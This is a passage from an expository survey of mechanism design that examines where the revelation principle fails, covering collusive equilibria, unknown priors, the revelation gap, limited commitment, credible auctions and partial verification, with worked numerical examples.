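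If it were common knowledge that the project is good, both players could invest. A player who has received a thousand messages has the same first two thousand or so levels of beliefs as a player with common knowledge, but only the player with common knowledge can justify investing. A planner who elicited only the first hundred levels would conclude that the two were the same type.

The problem becomes much smaller if the designer knows which game the agents will play. *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026) fixes one finite game and records only the actions that a player can still justify after each round of reasoning. In the investment game, it is enough to know the round, if any, in which a player rules out investing. Player 2 rules it out in round 1 if he has received no message, because investing can be worthwhile only if the project is good with probability at least ⅔. Player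 1 rules it out in round 2 if she knows the project is good but has received no reply.

This record is far simpler than a belief hierarchy. Even with two states, a level-1 belief can be any number between 0 and 1, and a level-2 belief is a probability distribution over states and such numbers. In Gossner and Veiel's record, the set of justifiable actions can only shrink, so it changes finitely many times. They prove that for any finite game, a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed number of internal states) generates all possible records. They also prove that no smaller description lets an analyst carry out every round of the reasoning.

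Their description works only for the chosen game. It is useful to an economist predicting how people will behave under existing rules, or to someone deciding what information to give those people. A designer who is still choosing among mechanisms cannot rely on it, because a distinction that has no effect in one game may matter in another.

### What choices leave out

No number of mechanisms would reveal an agent's preferences about situations she considers impossible. Suppose agent 1 is certain that agent 2 values the object at 60. She will pay nothing for a claim to the object that is valid only if agent 2 values it at 30, whether the object would then be worth nothing or 90 to her. The seller therefore cannot learn from her choices how much she would want the object if she discovered that agent 2 valued it at 30.

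Gul and Pesendorfer (2016), in *Interdependent preference models as a theory of intentions*, use a richer notion of type that covers such cases. Their *behavioural type* describes a person's observable characteristics and personality, and it determines how the person's preferences would vary with the other person's type, including types the person does not expect to meet. They use it to distinguish people who are truly generous from those who are generous for strategic reasons. Bergemann and colleagues do not include this counterfactual information in a type because they study static games, in which an agent responds only to what she thinks possible. In a game with several stages, she might face an opponent she had ruled out, but their theorem does not cover such games.

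The theorem also assumes that each agent's preferences are fixed before the designer chooses a mechanism. This excludes people whose preferences depend on the rules, such as the agents in Bierbrauer and Netzer's model, who judge an offer by the alternatives that the other person turned down. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's *Psychological Game Theory* (2019) surveys a wider class of motives, including emotions and concern for one's image, that make preferences depend directly on people's beliefs. For example, someone who hates to disappoint others will give more if the recipient expects more, and the recipient's expectations depend on the game they are playing. What a designer learns about such a person from one mechanism may therefore poorly predict their behavior in another.

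## When there are several equilibria or the prior is unknown

A direct mechanism copies one equilibrium of the original mechanism and relies on one prior. Even if all agents have fixed preferences and maximise expected utility, they may settle on a different equilibrium, or the prior may be wrong.

### Agents who lie together

An incentive constraint ensures that no agent gains by lying while everyone else is honest, but it does not rule out an equilibrium in which several agents lie at once. Demski and Sappington (1984), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Multiple Agents*, studied a principal who hires two agents, each of whom knows their own productivity and something about the other's. Among the contracts that make honesty an equilibrium, those that are best for the principal can also have an untruthful equilibrium that both agents prefer and that leaves the principal worse off.

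A simplified version shows how this happens. Two workers know whether a job is easy or hard, and their employer does not. Each unit of output costs a worker 1 on an easy job and 3 on a hard one. The employer asks both workers and applies these rules:

- If both say "easy", each makes 4 units for a payment of 6.
- If both say "hard", each makes 2 units for a payment of 7.
- If their reports differ, neither works and neither gets any money.

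If both workers are honest, each earns 2 on an easy job and 1 on a hard one, while a worker who lies when the other is honest earns nothing. But if the job is easy and both say "hard", each earns 5, and neither can gain by changing only their own report. The employer then pays 14 for 4 units instead of 12 for 8.

Demski and Sappington remedy this by making honesty a dominant strategy for one agent, so that the other's best response is also honest. Here, worker 1's contract could not depend on worker 2's report. She could then earn 5 on an easy job by saying "hard", so the employer would have to pay her more than 9, instead of 6, for the four units.

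Ma, Moore and Turnbull (1988), in *Stopping Agents from "Cheating"*, found a remedy that costs the principal nothing. The principal offers one agent extra output options, and the agent's choice among them signals whether the other is cheating. In the example, worker 1 gets one extra option. If worker 2 says "hard", it lets her make 4 units for 12, and he gets no work. If he says "easy", it gives her nothing, and he makes the usual 4 units for 6. On an easy job, the workers earn (worker 1's profit first):

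| | Worker 2 says "easy" | Worker 2 says "hard" |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 says "easy" | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Worker 1 says "hard" | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| Worker 1 takes the extra option | 0, 2 | 8, 0 |

When the job is easy, worker 1 now has no reason to say "hard". The extra option is better for her if there is any chance that worker 2 will say "hard", and saying "easy" is better if there is none. Worker 2 therefore expects her to say "easy" or take the option. In both cases he earns 2 by saying "easy" and nothing by saying "hard", so he says "easy", and so does she. When the job is hard, the extra option would earn her 12 − 12 = 0, less than the 1 she gets from honesty, and both workers say "hard".

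Nobody takes the extra option in equilibrium, so it costs nothing. For the same reason, the construction behind the revelation principle would remove it, and the equilibrium in which both workers lie would return.

*Implementation via Augmented Revelation Mechanisms* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 1990) generalizes this repair by showing that if some mechanism fully implements a rule, so does a direct mechanism with additional messages. De Clippel's decoys are also messages that nobody sends, but they keep an agent's own choice from changing, while the messages here give an agent a reason to break up a joint lie.

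### When every bad equilibrium can be removed

Palfrey (1995), in *Implementation Theory*, divides full implementation into two requirements, incentive compatibility and uniqueness. Incentive compatibility can be easy to achieve without uniqueness. Suppose at least three agents know one another's preferences. The designer asks each agent to report everybody's preferences, and applies the social choice function to the common report if all agents agree, or all but one. No agent can change the outcome by deviating alone from a unanimous report, so for any social choice function, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and so is every other unanimous report.

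*Implementation with Incomplete Information in Exchange Economies* (Palfrey and Srivastava, 1989) shows that a rule must satisfy *Bayesian monotonicity* for uniqueness. Roughly, for every joint lie that would lead to a wrong outcome, the designer must be able to offer some agent an alternative that she would take if the others were lying but not if they were honest. Making 4 units for 12 is such an alternative, because a worker prefers it to making 2 units for 7 only if the job is easy. With at least three agents, Bayesian monotonicity and a slightly stronger form of incentive compatibility are together sufficient.

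The requirements are weaker if agents never use weakly dominated strategies, meaning those for which some other strategy always does at least as well and sometimes does better. Palfrey and Srivastava (1989), in *Mechanism Design with Incomplete Information*, prove that any incentive-compatible rule can then be the unique equilibrium outcome of some mechanism if agents have *private values* (each agent's utility depends only on their own type). In the second-price auction, excluding weakly dominated strategies rules out the equilibrium in which buyer 1 always bids 100 and buyer 2 always bids 0, since each would always do at least as well, and sometimes better, by bidding their value.

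A truthful equilibrium can be robust in other ways even when the mechanism also has an untruthful one. *Market tallies* (2026) studies a mechanism for efficient trade in which honesty remains optimal even if agents learn one another's types. It shows that when the full census of types is public, the mechanism also has an equilibrium with false reports and no trade.

### The principle as a form of optimism

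The direct mechanism may have worse equilibria, and how much this matters depends on how the designer values a mechanism with several equilibria. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, considers designers who assign each mechanism a value between their payoffs in its worst and best equilibria, and whose valuations change only slightly when the equilibrium payoffs change slightly. Whitmeyer proves that such a designer can restrict attention to truthful direct mechanisms in every environment if and only if she values each mechanism by its best equilibrium. The "if" part is the classical revelation principle, and the "only if" part is new.

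The proof uses an example with two agents, each equally likely to be of type 0 or type 1. The outcome is the pair of messages they send. In the direct mechanism the only messages are 0 and 1, and each agent wants to tell the truth if the other does and to lie if the other lies. In an indirect mechanism, they can also send a third message, C. Agent 1's payoffs are as follows, and agent 2's are symmetric.

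| | Agent 2 tells the truth | Agent 2 lies | Agent 2 sends C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 tells the truth | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 lies | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Agent 1 sends C | −½ | 1 | −½ |

Suppose the designer gets 10 if both agents tell the truth, 6 if both lie, and 4 if only one lies. If either agent sends C, the designer gets 6.

Without C, it is an equilibrium for both agents to tell the truth, and also for both to lie. In the remaining equilibria, each agent lies half the time on average, and the designer expects ¼ × 10 + ¼ × 6 + ½ × 4 = 6. The mechanism is worth 10 to a designer who assumes the best equilibrium, 6 to one who assumes the worst, and 8 to one who averages these two amounts.

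With C available, lying is worse than sending C whatever the other agent does. Once both agents rule out lying, telling the truth is better than sending C. The indirect mechanism therefore has only one equilibrium, in which both agents tell the truth, and every designer values it at 10.

No direct mechanism can match this. For each of the four combinations of types, only one outcome gives the designer 10, and these four outcomes are all different. Two agents with two reports each can produce only four combinations of reports, so none is left for an outcome that includes C. Apart from relabelling the reports, the original direct mechanism is therefore the only one with an equilibrium that gives the designer 10, and it also has the equilibrium in which both agents lie. Direct mechanisms that come close to 10 have an equilibrium close to this one, because the agents strictly prefer not to deviate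 from it.

Whitmeyer also proves the theorem for private values and independent types, so it doesn't depend on agents caring whether someone else's report is true, which may seem contrived. The theorem concerns all environments together, so a pessimistic designer may lose nothing in a particular one. She can check by working out the agents' best responses when others lie, which the usual incentive constraints don't cover.

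Players who expect different things of each other may not reach an equilibrium at all, as Hammond points out. So agents may not reach the honest equilibrium, even if it seems the natural one to expect. In the example, one agent might be honest while the other lies, which gives the designer only 4.

### Using bets to remove lies

If the designer can use money freely, she does not need to assume that agents will play the equilibrium she prefers. Whitmeyer proves this for private values, independent types and payoffs in which money enters as an additive term. For any equilibrium of any mechanism in which every type is willing to take part, some direct mechanism gives the designer almost the same payoff and has truthful reporting as its only equilibrium.

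Side bets on the agents' reports can remove an unwanted equilibrium. Suppose two agents are each equally likely to be of type A or type B, and a direct mechanism has an equilibrium in which both always report A. The designer adds a bet in which agent 1 wins 100 from agent 2 if the reports match and loses 100 to agent 2 if they differ. If the other agent is honest, an agent's bet is worth zero on average whatever that agent reports, so honesty is as attractive as before. But if both always report A, agent 2 loses 100 every time and could win 100 by reporting B.

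With large enough stakes, each agent must make each report about as often as the corresponding type occurs, or the other agent would exploit the pattern. With private values and independent types, an opponent whose reports have the right frequencies is equivalent to an honest one. Honesty is then the best response if it is strictly better than lying when opponents are honest. To ensure this, the designer mixes in a small amount of another mechanism that strictly rewards honesty, so she only comes close to the original payoff. Whitmeyer's proof also gives one agent much smaller stakes than the rest.

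The bets would not work in the example with message C. Two agents who always lie in that example report 0 and 1 equally often, just as honest agents do, and each gains from lying only because the other's report is false.

The stakes may also be more than agents can pay, and risk-averse agents would want compensation for them. The designer has to know how common each type is. If agent 2 is honest and type A actually occurs 60 per cent of the time, agent 1 can gain 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average by always reporting A.

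### A price rule built for the wrong prior

The direct version of the first-price auction depends on the prior even without side bets. For two buyers with uniform values, it charges the winner half the winning report. Suppose high values are in fact more common, so that the probability of a value below v is v² instead of v. If the rival is honest, a buyer with value v who reports r wins with probability r² and expects to gain r²(v − r/2). For a buyer with value 0.6:

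| Report | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (true) | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.1225 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.128 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.1215 |

Her best report is 4/3 of her value, and her rival has the same reason to exaggerate. In an ordinary first-price auction with this prior, both buyers would bid two thirds of their values. The direct mechanism turns a report into a bid of half its size, so a report of 4v/3 amounts to a bid of 2v/3. But the seller accepts no report above 1, which limits bids to ½. In equilibrium, buyers with values up to about 0.61 report 4/3 of their value, and buyers with higher values report 1.

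If the seller breaks ties with a coin toss, the toss determines who gets the object 39 per cent of the time, even when one buyer values it far more than the other. The seller earns about 0.48 on average, compared with 0.53 in an ordinary first-price auction. The seller earns more in the ordinary auction because the buyers know the prior and adjust their bids to it.

The seller can detect the mistake from the reports. Under the half-price rule, honesty is optimal for every value only if the rival's reports are uniformly distributed. If the reports have any other distribution, buyers are lying or at least could gain by lying. In this example, 63 per cent of reports are exactly 1, and none fall between about 0.81 and 1.

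The second-price auction avoids the problem because bidding one's value is optimal whatever the rival's distribution. Under the new prior, it also earns 0.53 on average. A designer who can use a strategy-proof mechanism without giving up anything she wants does not need to know the prior to get agents to report truthfully.

Feffer and Tokarski (2026), in *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms*, point out that the revelation principle therefore does not associate the first-price auction with any single direct mechanism. The auction's rules for a bid of 0.3 are the same under every prior, but the direct version has to charge half the report under one prior and two thirds under another. They call two mechanisms *strategically analogous* if relabelling actions and types turns the payoffs of one into those of the other, so someone who understands one can work out how to play the other.

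An auctioneer could, for example, keep a familiar format and change only the reserve price, the lowest bid she accepts. One strategically analogous class contains a revenue-maximising auction for every *regular* prior under which the bidders are alike. A prior is regular if marginal revenue never rises as the seller lowers the price to sell more often. The class contains no revenue-maximising auction for some other priors, because maximising revenue under them requires choosing the winner at random.

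### When the designer knows only a set of priors

Suppose the agents know the prior, but the designer knows only that it belongs to some set. She needs one direct mechanism in which honesty is an equilibrium under every prior in the set. Whitmeyer shows that the revelation principle can then fail, however the designer treats her uncertainty about the prior, unless the set has *common interim beliefs*. A set has this property if every agent with more than one possible type, after learning their own type, has the same beliefs about the others under every prior in the set.

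If at least two agents have at least two types each, common interim beliefs allow only a single prior. Let p and q be two priors in the set. If agent 1's beliefs given θ₁ are the same under both, the ratio p(θ)/q(θ) can depend only on θ₁. By the same argument for agent 2, it can depend only on θ₂. The ratio must therefore be constant, and it equals 1 because the probabilities add up to 1 under both priors.

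Even when the condition holds, the direct mechanism can be worse. Whitmeyer's proof uses an agent who knows the prior but has no other private information. For example, a doctor might know how common two illnesses are locally but not which one a patient has. The patient knows from the symptoms but prefers pills to injections either way. Pills cure illness 0 and injections cure illness 1. The doctor and the health service both get 10 if the treatment works and 0 otherwise. In some towns 80 per cent of patients have illness 0, and in others 20 per cent do.

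If the health service lets the doctor choose, the doctor picks the treatment for the more common illness, and the health service expects 8 in every town. In a direct mechanism, the doctor has no type to report. The treatment can't depend on the patient's report, because every patient would give whichever report made pills more likely. The health service can therefore only prescribe pills with some fixed probability. A fifty-fifty chance gives it 5 in every town, and always prescribing pills gives it 8 in some towns and 2 in others. Only a designer who judges a mechanism by the most favourable prior would count always prescribing pills as equal to getting 8 in every town.

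The direct mechanism fails here because it leaves out part of what the doctor knows. Whitmeyer shows that if agents report the prior along with their types, the revelation principle holds again for designers who assume agents play the best equilibrium.

Economists have designed mechanisms that ask several agents for the prior, check their answers against each other and achieve almost what a fully informed designer could, according to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026). Hartline treats these results as a sign that the model is missing something, and *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design (Prior-independent Auctions for Budgeted Agents)* (Feng and Hartline, 2018) calls such mechanisms fragile and impractical. Buyers may also gain by lying about the distribution. *Ex-Ante Truthful Distribution-Reporting Mechanisms* (2025) notes that Myerson's revenue-maximising auction gives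 buyers no reason to lie about their values once the seller knows the distributions, but does not elicit the distributions truthfully.

### The revelation gap

Feng and Hartline instead ask how much a designer loses by using only mechanisms in which agents report their types honestly under every prior. A mechanism's ratio for a given prior is what it achieves divided by what the best mechanism for that prior would achieve. Its guarantee is its lowest ratio over all priors the designer considers possible. If ρ is the best guarantee of any mechanism and ρₜ the best guarantee of a truthful one, Hartline defines the *revelation gap* as 1 − ρₜ/ρ.

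| Goal | Best truthful guarantee | Best guarantee overall | Revelation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from trade between one buyer and one seller | 0 | At least 0.5 | 1 |
| Welfare in an auction where all bidders have the same budget | 0.37 to 0.99 | 1 | 0.01 to 0.63 |
| Revenue from one buyer, given one sample value | 0.644 to 0.648 | 0.772 to 0.931 | 0.16 to 0.31 |

The ranges reflect what theorists have not yet settled. In the second and third rows, the priors also have to satisfy regularity conditions.

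For trade, a simple mechanism guarantees half of the gains that the best mechanism for the prior would achieve. A coin toss selects one trader to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other. The selected trader knows the prior and makes her best offer, which earns her at least as much as any other mechanism would. Since the gains from trade are the sum of the two traders' profits, and each trader proposes half the time, the mechanism achieves at least half of those gains.

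No truthful mechanism that avoids a deficit can guarantee any positive fraction of the gains from trade. The guarantee would have to hold even under priors that make both values certain, so honesty would have to be optimal for every pair of values. Let ρ be the lowest probability of trade over all pairs in which the buyer's value v exceeds the seller's cost c, and take a pair where trade has this probability. The buyer could claim a value barely above c, still trade with probability at least ρ, and pay hardly more than c when they trade. Honesty must therefore give him at least ρ(v − c). By the same argument, the seller must also get at least ρ(v − c). Without a deficit, the two together can't get more than the expected gain from trade, which is only ρ(v − c), so ρ must be 0.

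In the auction with budgets, the seller wants the bidder who values the object most to win, but no bidder can pay more than a fixed amount. In an *all-pay auction*, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays their bid. Feng and Hartline build on an earlier result that this auction has a unique equilibrium, which is optimal for every prior that satisfies their regularity condition. For two bidders with values distributed uniformly between 0 and 5.5 and a budget of 1, they show that a truthful mechanism can achieve at most 99 per cent of the optimum. The 1 per cent loss is more significant than it seems, because without budgets, giving the object to one of two bidders with uniform values at random already achieves 75 per cent.

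The effect of the agent's knowledge is easiest to see in the third setting. A seller has one buyer and knows one value drawn at random from the same distribution as the buyer's. Feng, Hartline and Li (2021), in *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples*, show that a truthful mechanism amounts to a price that depends on this sample. They design a better mechanism. In Hartline's simple description of it, the buyer must accept or refuse the object at a price of 0.824 times the sample before she sees the sample.

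Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The buyer knows that the sample averages 50, so she expects to pay 41.20 and accepts if her value is higher. This happens 58.8 per cent of the time, and the seller earns 24.23 on average. A seller who knew the distribution would charge 50 and earn 25. If the seller instead let the buyer see the price first, the best multiple of the sample would be 0.75, which earns only 18.75. Making the buyer decide before she sees the sample lets the seller use the buyer's knowledge of the average.

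The buyer's knowledge also limits what the seller can achieve. If every buyer had the same value, the buyer would know the sample exactly and could imitate buyers from another distribution. No mechanism can therefore guarantee more than 93.1 per cent.

All three comparisons assume that agents know the prior and can work out their equilibrium strategies. A truthful mechanism does not need anyone to know the prior, an advantage that Feng and colleagues acknowledge. If the agents, like the designer, did not know the prior, the proposer in the trading mechanism would have no good way to choose an offer.

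### What the designer learns from messages

A designer who runs the same mechanism many times could try to learn the prior. In *Stable Mechanisms*, Feng and Liu (2026) assume she knows the agents' strategies and observes how often they send each message. They call a mechanism *stable* if it is optimal under some prior that fits these observations.

The ordinary revelation principle doesn't help here, because a direct mechanism reveals the whole distribution of types, while the original may reveal much less. For example, a posted price reveals only how many buyers are willing to pay it. Feng and Liu therefore represent each mechanism as a direct one with a filter that adds noise to the honest reports before the designer sees them. They prove that every incentive-compatible mechanism can be represented this way, with the same outcomes and the same information for the designer.

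Suppose 60 per cent of buyers value a product at about $10 and the rest at about $30. A seller who charges $10 sells to everyone and earns $10 per buyer, but she would earn $12 per buyer if she charged $30. She has no reason to change her price, because her sales are consistent with every buyer valuing the product at $10, and $10 would then be the optimal price.

Feng and Liu ask whether a mechanism remains stable if the designer also learns a small piece of the truth about the distribution. A posted price remains stable exactly when small changes to it would not raise revenue. The price of $10 is stable in this sense, so the seller could go on charging too little indefinitely. If revenue as a function of price has only one peak, only an optimal price is stable.

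## When the designer cannot commit, lying is limited, or designers compete

The proof of the revelation principle assumes that the designer commits in advance to what she will do with every report, that an agent can report any type, and that each agent deals with only one designer. If any of these assumptions is false, a direct mechanism can create temptations for an agent, a rival designer or the designer herself that the original mechanism did not. For example, a seller who cannot commit may want to use what she learns from a buyer's messages in later dealings with that buyer.

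### A seller who uses what she learns

Suppose a seller has one durable object and meets the same buyer in two periods. The buyer values it at 60 or 20, with equal probability. For both the seller and the buyer, a dollar in period 2 is worth 80 cents in period 1. If the object is still unsold after period 1, the seller sets a new price. She charges 60 if she thinks the buyer's value is 60 with probability at least ⅓, since her expected revenue is then at least ⅓ × 60 = 20, which is what she would get by charging 20. Otherwise she charges 20.

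A seller who could commit would charge 60 in both periods and earn 30 on average. Without commitment, this plan fails. If every high-value buyer bought in period 1, the seller would infer from a refusal that the value was 20 and cut the price to 20. A high-value buyer would therefore gain 0.8 × 40 = 32 by waiting, so she reveals her value in period 1 only if the price is at most 28. With full revelation, the seller then earns ½ × 28 + ½ × 0.8 × 20 = 22.

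The seller does better if she learns less. Suppose she asks for 60 in both periods and a high-value buyer accepts in period 1 only half the time. After a refusal, the probability of a high value is ¼ ÷ ¾ = ⅓, so the seller is willing to keep the price at 60. The high-value buyer gains nothing by buying in either period, so is willing to randomise. The seller earns ¼ × 60 + 0.8 × ¼ × 60 = 27.

In the usual construction, the seller asks the buyer for her value and tosses the coin for her if she reports 60. But a seller who sees a report of 20, and believes it, will charge 20 in period 2, so a high-value buyer gains 32 by reporting 20. The ordinary proof fails here because it requires that a false report lead only to outcomes the agent could have obtained in the original mechanism. No message in the original could produce a price of 20, because the seller never became sure that the value was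 low.

In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, Bester and Strausz (2001) prove that a designer facing one agent can always use a direct mechanism, in which the agent reports her type. The truth is an optimal report, but she may not always give it. The result covers finitely many types and payoffs at which neither side could gain without the other losing. In the example, a buyer who reports 60 gets the object at 60 immediately, and one who reports 20 waits. Reporting 60 is optimal for a high-value buyer, but she does so only half the time.

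The version of the revelation principle for a designer who cannot fully commit does not carry over to several agents. Bester and Strausz gave a counterexample in which only one agent has private information. Evans and Reiche, in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, show that the principle does hold when only one agent has private information if the parties can make payments to each other beforehand, but not when more than one agent does.

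### Making the designer's knowledge part of the mechanism

Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, restore honest reporting by separating what the agent reports from what the designer learns. The agent privately reports her type to a mechanism, which publicly produces an allocation and an *output message*. The designer can commit to how the mechanism works in the current period but not to later offers.

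In the example, the buyer honestly reports her value. If she reports 60, the device tosses a fair coin. On heads, it sells her the object for 60 and announces that the value is certainly 60. On tails, or if she reports 20, it sells nothing and announces that the value is 60 with probability ⅓. The seller sees only the announcement, so she still charges 60 in period 2. A high-value buyer now gains nothing by reporting 20, and a low-value buyer who reported 60 would risk paying 60 for an object worth 20 to her.

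Doval and Skreta prove that this form is general. For any equilibrium of a game in which the designer offers short-term mechanisms to one agent, there is an equivalent equilibrium with these features:

- the agent takes part and reports her type truthfully;
- the output message is a probability distribution over types, and it is exactly what the designer believes after seeing it;
- the allocation depends on the report only through that belief.

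A belief is enough because it summarises everything in the original output that bears on the agent's type. The designer might also have used the original messages to randomise the allocation or to coordinate what happens next. In the new version, she randomises the allocation separately, and a random signal that both sides see does the coordinating. The allocation can depend on the agent's report only through the belief, because the designer sees the allocation and would otherwise learn more from it. To tailor the allocation more closely to the agent, the designer therefore has to learn more about the agent. With full commitment this would be harmless, because she could promise to ignore what she learned, but here she cannot.

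The designer again faces a list of constraints. The agent must be willing to take part and to be honest, and the designer's beliefs must average to the prior, since otherwise the designer could not rationally hold them. In the example, the average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½, which is the prior.

This reduction shows that no mechanism earns the seller more than 27. Let μ be the probability of a high value after some announcement, A the discounted chance that a high-value buyer then gets the object, and B the same chance for a low-value buyer. A high-value buyer can always imitate a low-value one, and gains 40 more than he does whenever he would get the object. The seller has to leave her that gain, so serving low-value buyers brings in 20 and costs 40. Each announcement therefore contributes at most

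W(μ) = 60μA − 20(1 − μ)B,

weighted by its probability.

| Announced probability of a high value | What the seller does | Contribution W(μ) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sells now | 60 |
| ⅓ | Waits, then charges 60 | 60 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 16 |
| 0 | Waits, then charges 20 | −20 × 0.8 = −16 |

The device in the example yields ¼ × 60 + ¾ × 16 = 27, and full revelation yields ½ × 60 − ½ × 16 = 22. Checking the seller's options at each belief shows that W(μ) never exceeds 66μ − 6. Beliefs must average ½, so no device can yield more than 66 × ½ − 6 = 27.

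A posted price is therefore optimal in this example. Doval and Skreta (2019), in *Optimal mechanism for the sale of a durable good*, reach the same conclusion for two values and an infinite horizon. With a continuum of values and two periods, however, they find that a seller can beat the best posted price by combining prices with rationing. Earlier work had missed this because it assumed that the designer sees the agent's message.

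The theorem needs a device that can hide the report from the designer, which is itself a form of commitment. It also assumes that the output message is public. If the designer alone saw it, she would have private information of her own, and her next offer would reveal some of it. Doval and Skreta leave that case open.

Commitment can also be a matter of degree. *Social Insurance, Information Revelation, and Lack of Commitment* considers a government that can break its promises at a cost. If the cost is infinite, people reveal everything about their circumstances, as in the ordinary theory. If it is low enough, full revelation is no longer optimal, and people to whom the government gives more weight reveal more and receive better insurance.

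Information can also leak from the designer to the agent, even if the designer keeps to one rule. *Calibrated Mechanism Design* (Doval and Smolin, 2026) describes a seller who knows whether demand is high or low. The two states are equally likely. The buyer's value is either 1 or ½, and it is 1 with probability ⅔ in the high state and ⅓ in the low state. The seller gives the object away in the low state and charges 3/2 in the high state. A buyer with value 1 expects to pay ⅔ × 3/2 = 1, and one with value ½ expects to pay ½, so both are willing to take part once, and the seller captures all the gains. If the same rule applies every period and the state never changes, the buyer learns the state from the first transaction and will not pay 3/2 after that.

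### An auctioneer who misstates the other bids

A designer may also break the rules of the current mechanism if nobody can tell. Suppose buyer 1 bids 60 in a second-price auction and buyer 2 bids 44. The auctioneer can tell buyer 1 that the other bid was 59 and charge her 59 instead of 44. Buyer 1 cannot detect the lie, because buyer 2 might have bid 59.

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) call a departure from the rules *safe* if everything each bidder observes could also have happened had the auctioneer followed the rules. A mechanism is *credible* if the auctioneer never gains from a safe deviation. They assume that she communicates with each bidder privately, as if by telephone. Auctioneers have similar freedom in practice. The large auction houses may legally call out fake bids, and some online advertising auctioneers have raised the minimum price after seeing the bids.

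The first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, which she knows. The ascending auction with an optimal reserve price is credible because a fake bid would lower the auctioneer's expected revenue. Suppose two buyers' values are uniform between 0 and 100, and the auctioneer starts at 50, the optimal reserve. Buyer 2 quits at 55. The auctioneer can sell to buyer 1 for 55, or pretend that buyer 2 is still bidding and go on to 60. She knows only that buyer 1's value lies between 55 and 100, so he would stay until 60 with probability 40/45, and the expected revenue from continuing is 53.33. A fake bid would raise expected revenue at prices below 50, but the auction starts at 50.

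A direct mechanism lacks this protection because the auctioneer learns everyone's value before she sets the price. If truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, the winner's payment has to depend on the others' reports, and the auctioneer can misstate those. In the ascending auction she never learns the winner's value, so she does not know how high she could raise the price before he quit. Akbarpour and Li conclude that considering only direct mechanisms loses generality here, and they instead search among protocols with any number and order of private messages.

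They assume that bidders' values are independent draws from the same regular distribution and that only winners pay. They prove that a revenue-maximising auction can then have any two of the following properties, but not all three.

| Auction, with optimal reserve | One sealed message per bidder | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price | Yes | Yes | No |
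| Ascending | No | Yes | Yes |

Under these assumptions, and some technical conditions for the ascending auction, each format is the only optimal auction with its pair of properties.

The result depends on what the auctioneer knows and how she communicates. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that if the seller's cost is private, even the optimal first-price auction stops being credible, while the ascending auction can still be credible. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) surveys designs that use a public broadcast channel, which prevents the auctioneer from telling bidders different things. Some of these designs achieve all three properties if the distribution of values satisfies a stronger regularity condition.

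### Agents who can tell only some lies

In the models so far, any type can claim to be any other, but people often can't do this. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied this case, known as *partial verification*, in 1986. Each type a has a set R(a) of types it can report, which always includes a itself.

Suppose there are three types of agent and two outcomes, x and y, and every agent prefers y to x. The designer wants x for type 1 and y for types 2 and 3.

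| True type | Reports it can make | Desired outcome | Outcome if the designer believes reports | Outcome if only a report of 3 earns y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | x | y (reports 2) | x |
| 2 | 2, 3 | y | y | y (reports 3) |
| 3 | 3 | y | y | y |

The designer fails if she believes every report, because type 1 claims to be type 2. No other rule can give her what she wants while keeping everyone honest, since an honest type 2 must get y and type 1 can make the same report. But she succeeds if she gives y only to those who report 3, because type 2 will then falsely report 3, which type 1 cannot do.

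The proof fails at the step where the designer sends each type's original message on its behalf. In the direct mechanism, an agent who reports 2 gets the outcome that a report of 3 would have produced in the original mechanism. Type 1 could not report 3, but it can report 2, so it can now get that outcome. The proof fails here because the direct mechanism adds an option, whereas with menu-dependent agents it failed because the direct mechanism removed options.

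The principle holds again under Green and Laffont's *nested range condition*:

if b ∈ R(a), then R(b) ⊆ R(a).

In words, if a can pass as b and b can pass as c, then a can pass as c. Type a could therefore have sent any message the designer sends on behalf of a reported b, so the usual proof still works. The condition is also necessary for the principle to hold for every goal and all preferences. When it fails, some a can pass as b, and b as c, but a cannot pass as c. The designer can then aim to give y to exactly the types that can report c, which repeats the pattern in the table.

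Some natural limits on lying satisfy the condition. An agent in an online market may be able to pretend that she arrived later than she did, but not earlier. If she can pass as someone who arrived at noon, and that person can pass as someone who arrived at two, then she can also pass as someone who arrived at two.

If the condition fails, the designer has to decide which lie each type should tell. This choice makes finding the best mechanism NP-hard when lying is limited. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* shows that the problem is NP-hard even when there are only two outcomes and all types have the same preferences, as in the table.

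### Evidence

Lies are often limited because agents have to back up their claims with documents. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, states the revelation principle for this case. Evidence is *normal* if each type can present one item or bundle that proves everything the type could prove. The designer can then consider only mechanisms in which agents honestly report their types and present this evidence. Normality fails if, for example, an applicant holds two certificates but may submit only one.

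Normality implies the nested range condition. Suppose the designer punishes anyone whose evidence does not match their claim, so that a can pass as b only by presenting b's strongest evidence. That evidence proves everything b can prove. If b can pass as c, this includes everything c's strongest evidence proves, so a can pass as c too.

Without normality, the designer can let agents announce a type at no cost before they submit evidence. The designer then asks for the evidence that the announced type would have submitted in the original mechanism, and anyone who fails to produce it gets a bad outcome. *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* (Kephart 2017), a thesis that extends a 2016 paper with Vincent Conitzer, describes this method, which comes from several earlier authors. In the example with three types, someone who announces type 2 has to make the verifiable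 report 3. Type 1 cannot make that report, but type 2 can, so everyone announces the truth.

Roland Strausz proposed counting the requested evidence as part of the outcome, which makes the revelation principle hold in its standard form. Kephart accepts this but doubts that it helps a designer find the best mechanism, because the designer still has to work out which evidence to request from each type, which was the hard part to begin with.

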